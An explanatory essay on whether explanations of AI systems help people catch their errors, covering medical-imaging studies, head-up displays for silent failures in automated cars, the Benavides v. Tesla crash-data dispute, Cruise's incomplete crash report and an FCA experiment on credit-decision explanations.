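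However, the constraints changed only the explanation, not the network that recommends the dose. If the network had really learned to lower the dose in such cases, the original explanation revealed a problem that the new one hides. The doctors and engineers made the explanation more convincing whether or not it is true, whereas the researchers who found the asthma error in the pneumonia model corrected the model itself.

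### Fifty-one studies of medical imaging

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI systems that read medical images. Most were small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. For each outcome, the table shows how many of the studies that measured it directly found that explanations improved it.

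| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Studies that found a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 |
| Clinicians trusted the AI more | 33 | 24 |
| Clinicians made better decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Clinicians were less likely to accept wrong advice | 6 | 2 |

The figure for better decisions is too high. One of the 23 studies is the experiment with neurosurgeons who read brain scans, and the review counts the whole 6-point rise in their accuracy as a benefit, although the heat map contributed only 0.8 of those points. The heat map changed some neurosurgeons' minds, but 31% of those changes were for the worse.

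Clinicians' opinions of an explanation are not a good substitute for measuring its effects. In one of the stronger studies, 27 eye specialists often overestimated how well they understood the AI's output. In another, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed AI explanations. The extra detail did not change their trust, but it made the explanations harder to understand and the diagnoses less accurate.

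Only four studies took place in hospitals with real or nearly real patients, and their results differed. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received an AI system's predictions and heat maps while treating patients with suspected COVID-19, but did not change their diagnoses. A study at three medical centres found that an explainable system helped doctors judge how far the arteries in patients' necks had narrowed. The systems, tasks and explanations all varied, so it is unclear which of these explains the different results.

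The review's most useful finding is that explanations based on clinical concepts, like those the melanoma program gives, looked more promising than heat maps and similar methods. Those methods appeared in 37 of the 51 studies, and clinicians often liked them, but they rarely improved diagnoses in the better studies. In one study, radiologists who read prostate scans gave heat maps poor ratings. In another, radiologists scored the same kind of scan more accurately with an interactive explanation based on clinical concepts. These studies had only 10 and 7 participants.

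In the two studies where explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong advice, the explanations were designed to make them think. One study showed 16 doctors similar past cases and left them to make the comparison, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The other gave 10 doctors the evidence both for and against a diagnosis, so they did not have to find the counterargument themselves.

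## Drivers facing failures the car does not announce

The driver of a partly automated car may have only a few seconds to make a decision and first has to notice that something is wrong, whereas a doctor reading a scan knows there is a decision to make and usually has minutes to make it.

In partial automation (Level 2 on the industry's scale), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and remains responsible. At Level 3, drivers may do something else until the car sends a takeover request. In *Highly automated driving*, a simulator study of a Level 3 car, the request was an alert on a side screen and an audio prompt. Drivers then had eight seconds to press a pedal, turn the wheel or push a button.

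A car can send a takeover request only if it detects a problem. If its software misses a pedestrian, the car drives on without sounding an alarm. Researchers call this a silent failure. *PADA-AD Test*, a paper on measuring takeovers, points out that Level 2 drivers have to spot such situations themselves.

Silent failures also happen on real roads. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes nine crashes involving Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), a camera-based driver-assistance system. FSD should warn the driver when sun glare, fog or dust blinds the cameras. In these crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, it detected the problem too late. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, also found crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated the warning software, but the update would have affected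 only three of the nine crashes. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, the investigation covers more than 3.2 million vehicles.

Investigators can reconstruct such crashes afterwards from logged data, but the driver needs the information before the crash.

### A missing box or a path through a pedestrian

Driving software detects the objects around the car, then plans a path past them. A head-up display, which projects images onto the driver's view of the road, can show both results by drawing a box around each detected object and a line along the planned path.

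Either image can reveal a failure without the car issuing a warning. If a pedestrian has no box, the software has probably missed them. If the line runs straight through the pedestrian, the car is not going to swerve or stop. The driver has to infer this by comparing the display with the road. Most clinicians failed to make a similar inference from the heat maps that highlighted patients' bones.

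A missing box is easy to overlook on a busy street where many objects have boxes. It also doesn't help when a parked van hides the pedestrian, because the driver cannot see that anyone lacks a box. The image of the planned path can give an earlier hint, since a driver may notice that the car is not going to slow down beside the van. But a path that looks smooth may also reassure a driver who has not seen the danger.

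### Six silent failures per driver

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of display in a driving simulator. The 48 participants were aged 23 to 42 and familiar with systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. Twelve drove without a display, 12 saw boxes around detected objects, 12 saw the car's planned path and 12 saw both. Half of each group drove by day and half at night.

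The researchers recorded their own drive along the route in simulation software, so they could control exactly when the car failed. Each driver sat in a realistic cabin on a moving platform and experienced six failures that the car did not announce, all in one drive. In three of them, the hazard was in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three, an object such as an advertising board or a parked car hid the hazard at first. Depending on the display, the box around the hazard was missing, the green line showing the planned path ran into the hazard, or both.

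After each failure, drivers rated their trust in the system and their situation awareness, which means noticing what is around them, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Awareness averaged 5.2, with a highest score of 7, and trust averaged 45.7, with scores from 0 to 91.

| Display | Situation awareness, compared with no display | Trust, compared with no display |
|---|---|---|
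| Detected objects | +0.61 | no significant difference |
| Planned path | no significant difference | +15.5 |
| Both | no significant difference | +20.8 |

The boxes improved awareness most, but the planned path was what raised trust. Adding the path to the boxes seems to have reduced awareness, since drivers who saw both scored 0.45 points lower than those who saw only boxes. Wang and colleagues suspect the combined display was too cluttered. Clutter is also one explanation for why a visible price formula led people to miss an apartment's unusual number of bathrooms.

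The increase in trust is a doubtful benefit, though Wang and colleagues count it as one. Drivers gave these ratings just after the car had failed to react to a hazard, and it failed six times in every group, so the extra 15 or 20 points cannot reflect a more reliable car. More trust without more awareness could be dangerous when the driver has to supervise the car.

### Did the displays help drivers take over?

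Drivers took over successfully in 186 events and failed in 32. These total 218 events, although 48 drivers facing six failures each should have produced 288. Display type had no significant effect on takeover success.

This result needs some care because the analysis adjusted for drivers' awareness. If a display helps by making drivers more aware, that adjustment removes part of the benefit from the estimate. Comparing the four groups' success rates directly would be a more natural test, but the paper does not report those rates.

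Wang and colleagues instead looked for an indirect benefit from the display, through drivers' awareness, using the same kind of mediation analysis as the car-price experiment. The table shows their results on the statistical model's scale, where positive numbers mean more successful takeovers than without a display. The last column is the sum of the two parts.

| Display | Through awareness | Direct | Sum |
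|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | +0.431 | +0.009 | +0.440 |
| Planned path | +0.327 | −0.342 | −0.015 |
| Both | +0.209 | −0.018 | +0.191 |

All three indirect effects were statistically significant, but the direct effects were not. Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays worked mainly by improving awareness. For the planned path, however, the direct effect cancels the indirect benefit almost exactly. The direct estimates are also very uncertain. The direct effect of the boxes could plausibly be anywhere from −0.68 to +0.70, so even the combined estimate of 0.440 is probably compatible with no effect.

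The indirect route also has the same weakness as in the car-price experiment, because participants gave their ratings after the outcome. Someone who has just braked in time may conclude that they were paying attention, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In their first analysis, the link between awareness and success also varied from display to display, but their mediation analysis used a single link for all of them.

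The study could easily have missed a real benefit. Wang and colleagues calculated that, with only 12 drivers per display, they had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They also had too few drivers to test whether displays help more at night or with hidden hazards, which is where drivers need help most. Other things being equal, the odds of a successful takeover were about 15 times higher by day than at night, and about nine times higher when the hazard was in plain view than when it was hidden.

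The paper gives conflicting accounts of drivers' awareness at night. In the results, drivers rated their awareness 0.25 points lower at night and their trust 7.6 points lower. In the discussion, Wang and colleagues say awareness was higher at night and attribute this to a "night-time vigilance effect" in which wary drivers watch more closely. The muscle recordings partly support this, since drivers more often tensed an arm or leg in preparation at night. But the published figures show lower awareness, and drivers took over less often at night, so the results section is probably right.

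The researchers also do not compare the displays on false alarms, though they classed takeovers outside the six events as errors. The simulator recorded a takeover whenever a driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake beyond a tenth of its travel. A display that makes drivers nervous enough to brake at every doubtful moment would improve their success rate too, just as a doctor can catch more of an AI system's errors by rejecting more of its advice. Needless braking is risky, especially with another car close behind.

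### Earlier experiments with windshield displays

Earlier experiments had more encouraging results. Jung, Labriola and Baek (2023), in *Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield*, also studied silent failures. Participants monitored an automated car in a simulator, with or without its planned route on the windshield, according to *Walking the Line*, an early description of the project. Wang and colleagues report that the projected route improved takeovers, although in their own experiment the planned path had almost no effect when the two parts are combined.

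*Augmented Reality Head-Up Display* (2022) describes an experiment at the Technical University of Munich in which 52 participants travelled through simulated city traffic. Each experienced one speed control malfunction and one steering malfunction, both without a takeover request. Participants with a head-up display took over significantly faster than those with a baseline display, and fewer of them crashed. Among those who avoided a crash, the two groups handled the car equally well after taking over, so the benefit came from reacting sooner.

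The Munich experiment compared only two displays, so each group had about twice as many drivers as in the study by Wang and colleagues. The larger groups may be why it found a clear effect, but the two studies also used different displays and failures. The head-up display also raised trust, which shows that a display can increase trust in a car and still help drivers catch its failures. Many participants still crashed with either display. The researchers concluded that partial automation in cities needs a fallback for when the driver does not react in time.

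When a car silently fails to detect an obstacle, its display also cannot show the driver a way around it. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review, reports that takeover requests work better when they indicate a path around the hazard than when they point at the obstacle. After a silent failure, the car can at most show the path it is about to take, and the driver still has to find a better one.

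### Trust, attention and the steering wheel

A display can help only drivers who look at it. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 34 people in a simulated Level 3 car in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*. A tablet in the car showed the speed limit, upcoming events such as roadworks, and whether the car's perception of its surroundings was excellent, medium or poor. When people drove themselves, they looked mainly at the road. When the car drove, they looked at the tablet for long periods, even though the researchers had given them no other task.

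This is a reason to put information on the windshield, where drivers can see it without looking away from the road. In the Munich experiment, drivers with the head-up display spent less of their time looking at the instrument cluster. But *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* concludes that keeping attention on the road does not by itself ensure that drivers respond adequately and in time.

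Trust makes the problem worse if it leads drivers to monitor less. Cai and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers who trusted automation more paid less attention to the road. If that also applies to head-up displays, showing the planned path might encourage drivers to look away. The harm would appear only after weeks or months of use, so a single drive with six failures cannot show it.

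A good display may need to lower drivers' trust in the automation. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier experiments on displays that show how uncertain the automation is. In one, a simple symbol resembling a person raised both situation awareness and trust. In the other, drivers who saw bars trusted the automation less but took control sooner. That second result could be what calibrated trust requires, although it would count as a failure if the aim were to increase trust. Showing uncertainty is still poor protection against silent failures, because the software may assign high confidence to a wrong judgement that the road is clear.

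Drivers can also learn what the car is doing by feeling the steering wheel move. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 people overtook slower traffic in a simulator. In every automated trial, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision without warning the driver. In one mode, the driver and the automation turned the wheel together, so the driver could feel where the car was steering. In the other, the automation released the wheel once the driver applied enough force.

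The more the driver's steering conflicted with the car's, the less drivers felt that the car understood them. They commented that gentle guidance in line with their intentions increased their sense of control and that a wheel that resisted them reduced it. Yet resistance may be the most useful signal in a silent failure, because it means the car is steering somewhere the driver does not want to go. George and colleagues recommend that cars communicate their intentions clearly and let drivers intervene without effort. The experiment did not include a visual display, and George and colleagues describe its results as preliminary.

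George and colleagues note that drivers remain legally responsible even as automation takes over much of their role and can weaken their sense of responsibility. Displays could give drivers a fairer chance of meeting that legal responsibility, but a manufacturer might also cite the display as proof that the driver should have noticed the danger.

Both recent experiments probably overstate how well drivers handle silent failures. Wang and colleagues included a practice failure, and George and colleagues warned participants that the car might misdetect objects and cause a collision. A commuter whose car has driven faultlessly for months has much less reason to check for missing boxes. Some drivers do not watch at all, and an image on the windshield cannot help a driver who is asleep. In September 2026, Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reported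 that a member of Congress had asked the US safety agency to act against misuse of Tesla's systems.

### Passengers who cannot take the wheel

Unlike a driver, a passenger in a driverless taxi cannot steer or brake, even if the display shows the planned path running through a pedestrian and the passenger sees the danger. A button that asks the car to pull over would be of little use with two seconds to spare. Because the passenger cannot act as a safeguard, the most the display can offer during the ride is confidence.

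Studies of displays that explain a car's actions mostly measure how people feel. *What's Happening* (2025) reports that users trusted a simulated autonomous car more when it explained its actions through a map, text, an overhead view and a talking language model. Most participants were young or middle-aged and connected with colleges or universities.

Colley and colleagues went further and used a program to adjust a driverless car's display to each person's ratings. Their 74 participants watched simulated rides on their own computers. The display had 16 settings, such as whether to show the car's planned path and how transparent to make it. After a ride, participants rated their trust, how safe they felt, how hard they had to think and how attractive they found the display. The program then chose new settings, and would stop early only if someone gave perfect marks for everything.

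The researchers froze the display after the first day for some participants and let the program keep adjusting it for others. Among participants whose display kept adjusting, average trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 over three days, and perceived safety rose from 1.4 to 2.2 on a scale from −3 to +3. Perceived safety hardly changed among those with a frozen display.

The program changed only the overlay, so the car was no safer on the third day than on the first. Because the program adjusted the overlay to raise ratings, it could presumably also make people trust a badly designed car. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that all their outcomes are subjective and warn that people can trust automated cars too much. Comfort still has some value for passengers in a safe car, and people who are needlessly afraid may refuse to use one.

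Wrong explanations may alert passengers that something is amiss. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), a dissertation, tested explanations containing errors on 232 people in simulated drives and concluded that explanations need to be accurate to foster trust, reliance and confidence. But passengers cannot rely on wrong explanations to reveal failures, because a sensible explanation can accompany a bad decision, as it can in medicine.

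Riders' trust also depended on their own experience of riding, the absence of news about accidents, government oversight and their knowledge of the technology, according to *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026). Trust fell in bad weather, and one rider explained that rain would affect the car's cameras and sensors. This is a simple form of calibrated trust, and it matters because riders can act on it before they get in. A taxi company's crash record in the rain would be more useful for deciding whether to ride than anything on the screen during the trip.

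## Crash data and liability in Benavides v. Tesla

After a crash in a partly automated car, a court may have to divide the blame between the driver and the manufacturer. A federal jury in Miami did this in *Benavides v. Tesla*, using data from the car's computer that the victims' lawyers had spent well over a year trying to get.

*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes what happened, and the two sides agree on most of it. On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, a Level 2 system that required him to watch the road. Autopilot's limit there was 45 mph, but McGee was pressing the accelerator, which raised the speed to 62 mph and left the automatic steering on.

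McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt. McGee told the emergency operator that he had not been looking. He later settled with the plaintiffs, who also sued Tesla.

### The file Tesla said it did not have

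After a serious crash, a Tesla's computer packs data from the moments before impact into a single file, which the company calls a snapshot. The *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) explains that the car sends this file to Tesla, whose system unpacks it and distributes the contents across its servers. Tesla can then produce an "augmented video" showing what the software detected and what it was about to do.

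McGee's car sent its snapshot to Tesla's servers within about three minutes. After the servers confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion, which left Tesla with the only copy that anyone could easily read. This procedure is standard practice, according to testimony reported in Thadani and Siddiqui's Washington Post article, *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*.

The police were the first to ask Tesla for the crash data. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) quotes the trial testimony of David Riso, the Florida Highway Patrol's investigator, who said a Tesla lawyer told him he didn't need a subpoena and dictated what to put in a letter instead. Riso received call logs and the owner's manual, but not the Autopilot data. In June 2019 he took the car's two main computers to a Tesla service centre,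 where a technician told him the data were corrupted. The technician swore he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla later withdrew that statement because it had found evidence that he had.

The victims' lawyers requested the data in May 2023. Tesla found video from the front camera and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. It had searched its index for the ID numbers of the computer and the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent one.

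In August 2024 the lawyers obtained the two computers, which the Highway Patrol had kept for five years. They hired a specialist known online as greentheonly, who was experienced in recovering data from damaged Teslas. Within minutes of opening a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory, he found the data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla then admitted that the file had been on its servers all along.

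Judge Beth Bloom reviewed the depositions before trial and did not find enough evidence that Tesla had hidden or tried to destroy the data on purpose, although a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database. In her sanctions order, she called the failure negligent, whereas Electrek accuses Tesla of deliberate deception. The plaintiffs had asked her to rule in their favour without a trial, or at least to treat the car as defective. She refused both requests, partly because they had the data three months before the trial, but made Tesla repay what the search had cost them.

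Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the Washington Post that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. He told the jury that Tesla would never have hidden the data because they helped its case. He may be right, but if a missing index entry can make a manufacturer lose track of the best evidence about a death, victims depend on luck. In this case, the police had kept the computers and nothing had overwritten the deleted data.

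### What the data showed the jury

The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot should not have operated on a road like this one, that it did too little to keep drivers attentive, and that the car should have warned McGee or braked. They also claimed that Tesla had not adequately warned drivers about the system's limits.

The table compares evidence from the car with Tesla's responses in its motion to overturn the verdict (Tesla, 2025). The map data come from trial transcripts quoted by Electrek, and the other evidence comes from the court's pre-trial order.

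| Question for the jury | Evidence from the car | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Should Autopilot have worked on this road? | The map marked the area as a "restricted Autosteer zone", but Autopilot stayed on | Only one 2019 model restricted its system to certain roads, and that system was hands-free |
| Did the car do enough to keep McGee attentive? | It had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times in three months, including once on this drive | Checking for hands on the wheel was normal in 2019, and his were on it for the last 20 seconds |
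| Should the car have warned him or braked? | It detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no audible warning of them and did not brake | Such systems reacted only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and McGee was pressing the accelerator |

The lockouts, which Tesla calls "strikeouts", followed repeated warnings for inattention. McGee often ended one by pulling over and shifting into park, then back into drive. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, one of the plaintiffs' experts thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash, but Tesla called this speculative.

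Both sides thought the augmented video helped their case. It shows the software detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, or about 91 feet per second, the car would have reached them in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs also claimed that the radar had picked up the Tahoe from more than 350 feet, almost four seconds away, and stressed that the software had planned a path straight through it without alerting McGee that the road was ending. Tesla pointed out that an attentive driver would have had plenty of time. McGee agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds away.

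In response to the video, Tesla also said the car had recognised these hazards only in "shadow mode", in which software collects data for developing future features but cannot brake or steer. If so, the video proves that the software recognised a pedestrian, but not that the car could have responded. Tesla added that a car that braked for objects outside its lane would sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind might hit it.

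This is a reasonable defence of the emergency brakes, but it does not address the complaint about the road, because switching Autopilot off in a restricted zone requires only a map. The plaintiffs still had to show that doing so would have prevented the crash. That was difficult because their own experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot.

Tesla's strongest argument was about McGee, who was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator. He knew the road and admitted that stopping at the sign was his job. Tesla argued that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped under those conditions, and one of the plaintiffs' experts accepted that no Level 2 car of the time could have stopped at the sign by itself.

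### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which implies that the jury valued their total losses at about $129 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total Tesla owed to about $243 million.

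The victims were bystanders, which mattered because in most US states a driver who was 67% to blame would have collected nothing. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers.

Tesla argues that the dispute over the snapshot turned the jury against the company. Bloom had ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt". Tesla's motion quotes Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, as telling the press that the jury understood the punitive damages were for covering up data.

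This objection has some force, because a company's conduct in the years after a crash is weak evidence of whether its car was badly designed, and a jury angry about that conduct may be too quick to blame the design. But Cummings was not a juror, and a jury had other reasons to be angry. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports the views of two outside experts on automated vehicles, who emphasized Tesla's aggressive marketing and the fact that the victims had never agreed to take part in the use of Autopilot.

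In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

Business groups and three state attorneys general support Tesla's appeal. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the jury punished Tesla for offering one safety feature without adding several more, and that this will discourage manufacturers from offering any. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Punitive damages would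 then be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation.

The victims' side replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that Autopilot was defective and that McGee was misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla again urged the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The percentages and the damages could therefore still change.

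### What a car records, and who can read it

Most new cars contain an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data when a crash triggers it. US regulations do not require carmakers to install one, but any recorder they install must capture certain data, including speed, braking and use of the accelerator. The carmaker must also ensure that a tool for reading the data is commercially available. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belong to the car's owner or lessee. Recorders have long had to cover the five seconds before a crash, and a rule issued in December 2024 extends this to 20 seconds for future cars.

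This kind of recorder is accessible but records nothing about automation. It would have shown that McGee was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, but not that the software had detected a pedestrian. The US definition of its data explicitly excludes video. With only this record, the jury would have had much less evidence against Tesla, and the case against McGee would have looked complete.

The snapshot was far more informative, but Tesla controlled it. In Insurance Journal's report, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, says that victims' lawyers often obtain a large spreadsheet of the data a Tesla sends home after a crash. A memory card behind the dashboard holds more data, which can go back to the day of purchase. The format is proprietary, and Koopman calls extracting the data "super painful".

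The card is also easy to lose. Mike Nelson, a lawyer who spoke alongside Koopman, has had cases in which an insurer sold the wreck and its parts ended up across North America. He advises owners to ask the insurer to hold the car until they know what happened. Keeping the car may not be enough in future. Tesla has tightened access to the data, according to greentheonly, who told the Washington Post that he could not extract it from a similar crash today.

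Detailed records can also clear a manufacturer. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Texas crash in which a Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot.

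Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems or driverless cars. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. This prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the software shut down just before impact, as Autopilot did 1.65 seconds before McGee's car hit the Tahoe. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as fatal ones.

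The order gives regulators a list of crashes to investigate, but victims and their families still have to go to court to get the underlying data, including recordings. Companies report crashes on a form and may ask NHTSA to keep parts of it confidential.

International rules focus on whether the driver or the system was in control. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, requires a separate recorder for automated driving. It logs the time whenever the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or suffers a severe failure. The European Union also requires event data recorders in all new cars. The UN regulation does not apply in the United States, and its log would not have shown what the car had detected. The plaintiffs in Miami got their video because a court could order Tesla to hand over evidence and because they could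 afford experts who could find it.

### Cruise's missing twenty feet

Regulators can also punish a company for giving an incomplete account. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misjudged the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

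Cruise had video of the dragging, but its staff did not mention the dragging when they met regulators the next day. California's motor vehicle department said Cruise had shown it the footage only up to the car's first stop. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had intended to rely on the full video to show the dragging, but that internet problems had interfered with playing it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its early written reports to NHTSA.

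California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within the month. In 2024, the state's utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, and Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. Cruise also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. These sums were small for a General Motors subsidiary, and losing the permits did the company far more harm. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

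Cruise's regulators could act faster than the court in Miami because the company needed their permission to operate. In both cases, the company held a good recording, but outsiders at first had to rely on what its staff said about it. In Bovens's terms, a forum can question an actor's account properly only if it can check that account against more than the actor's own summary.

### Evidence without a readable neural network

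The plaintiffs in the Miami trial challenged decisions by Tesla's engineers and managers about where Autopilot would work, how it would check on drivers and which hazards would trigger the brakes. To judge those decisions, the jury needed to know what the car had detected and done, and what Tesla could have built instead. Nobody had to explain how Autopilot's neural network turns an image into the label "pedestrian", and a heat map would have added little.

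The logs alone were not sufficient either. Autopilot shut down 1.65 seconds before impact, and the car recorded no reason. Before trial, the two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the automatic brakes. Resolving a dispute like that, or determining whether shadow mode can influence the brakes, requires design documents and testimony from engineers.

They also disagreed about the warnings. In its motion, Tesla counts one audible alert and four visual ones in the last 75 seconds. According to the facts in the court's pre-trial order, a visual alert 66 seconds before impact warned McGee that cruise control would not brake, and no other alert followed until Autopilot shut down.

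A crash in which the software missed the pedestrian completely would raise harder questions for a court, which might ask whether the manufacturer should have known that its network often missed people at night. Even then, results from testing the network on pedestrians in the dark would probably be more useful than an explanation of a single failure.

Crash data help a court assign blame but come too late to help the driver. However, the 23 lockouts had given Tesla evidence of McGee's habits before the crash. According to the pre-trial order, Tesla recorded this misuse but neither gave him more training nor significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

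## Loan applicants asked to spot wrong credit decisions

Someone refused a credit card usually has only the lender's message to help them decide whether the refusal is a mistake worth challenging. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people do this in an experiment with 8,860 UK adults. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, published it in February 2025. People who learned more about how the algorithm worked caught fewer of its errors overall, although they felt more confident about disagreeing with it.

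### Five decisions and four explanations

The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. Each judged five credit card applications in random order. For each one, they imagined being the applicant and read a profile, which the researchers told them to treat as true. They then read a message from the lender with its decision and an explanation, and could accept the decision, challenge it or say they did not know. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make errors and paid them for every correct answer.

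The algorithm was a decision tree, a flow chart that sorts applicants through a series of simple questions. Belton and colleagues built it from credit records held by the FCA to predict whether a person would miss a payment in the next 12 months. It could use six facts: income, total credit card limit, the share of that limit in use, the share of credit already paid off, late payments, and debt collection accounts opened against the applicant in the past 24 months.

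The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of explanation:

- The data overview listed all six facts, with their sources and the averages for past applicants. It did not show which facts had counted.
- The key inputs message listed only the facts the algorithm had used for this applicant, how important each was, and whether it had raised or lowered the chance of approval.
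- The combination added sources and averages to the key inputs.
- The combination with rule also spelled out the exact rule that had produced the decision.

Two of the five decisions were correct, one an acceptance and one a rejection. The other three were wrong rejections. In one, the lender's data showed a debt collection account that did not exist according to the profile. In another, the algorithm considered only a single debt collection account and rejected an applicant with an income of £180,000. In the last, it considered four facts but ignored an income of £280,000.

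### Wrong facts and flawed reasoning

The nonexistent account is a data error because the algorithm used a wrong fact about the applicant. The other two are logic errors because the algorithm had the right facts but weighed them badly. Participants could find the data error by comparing the message with the profile. For the logic errors, they had to judge whether the applicant was likely to pay.

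Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a mortgage applicant whom a bank turns down, perhaps because its record of her debts and income is out of date. She knows her own finances, so the easiest remedy is for the bank to ask her whether its record is correct. It is harder for people to object that a pattern in the model does not fit their case. Huang and Grote give the example of a vegan whom a model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue, plausibly because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. He has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, but he can use this to contest the prediction only if he knows how diet, iron and fatigue are connected.

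The table shows the percentage of participants in each group who judged each decision correctly. The figures come from the regression results in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) and are not adjusted for age and sex.

| Decision | Data overview | Key inputs | Combination | Combination with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96.3 | 97.3 | 97.2 | 96.6 |
| Correct rejection | 93.6 | 95.0 | 93.7 | 93.5 |
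| Data error: nonexistent debt collection account | 92.5 | 95.4 | 95.3 | 93.0 |
| Logic error: considered only one fact | 76.8 | 71.5 | 70.9 | 58.9 |
| Logic error: ignored income | 51.3 | 40.0 | 36.7 | 31.5 |
| All five decisions | 82.1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 74.7 |

The data overview did best overall because people who saw it were much more likely to challenge flawed logic, by as much as 20 percentage points. They were two or three points worse than the key inputs and combination groups at noticing the data error. The FCA's *Research Note*, a web page summarising the experiment, says the overview "impaired" people's ability to identify this error, which is a strong word for such a small gap.

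The overall scores are less impressive than they look. All three errors were rejections, so a participant could have scored 80% without reading any explanation, by agreeing with the one acceptance and challenging every rejection. Most participants did not do this, since more than 93% in every group agreed with the correct rejection. But the overall score depends heavily on the unusual mix of cases. If nearly all of a lender's decisions were correct, the four groups would have almost the same overall score, despite the large difference in how many errors they caught.

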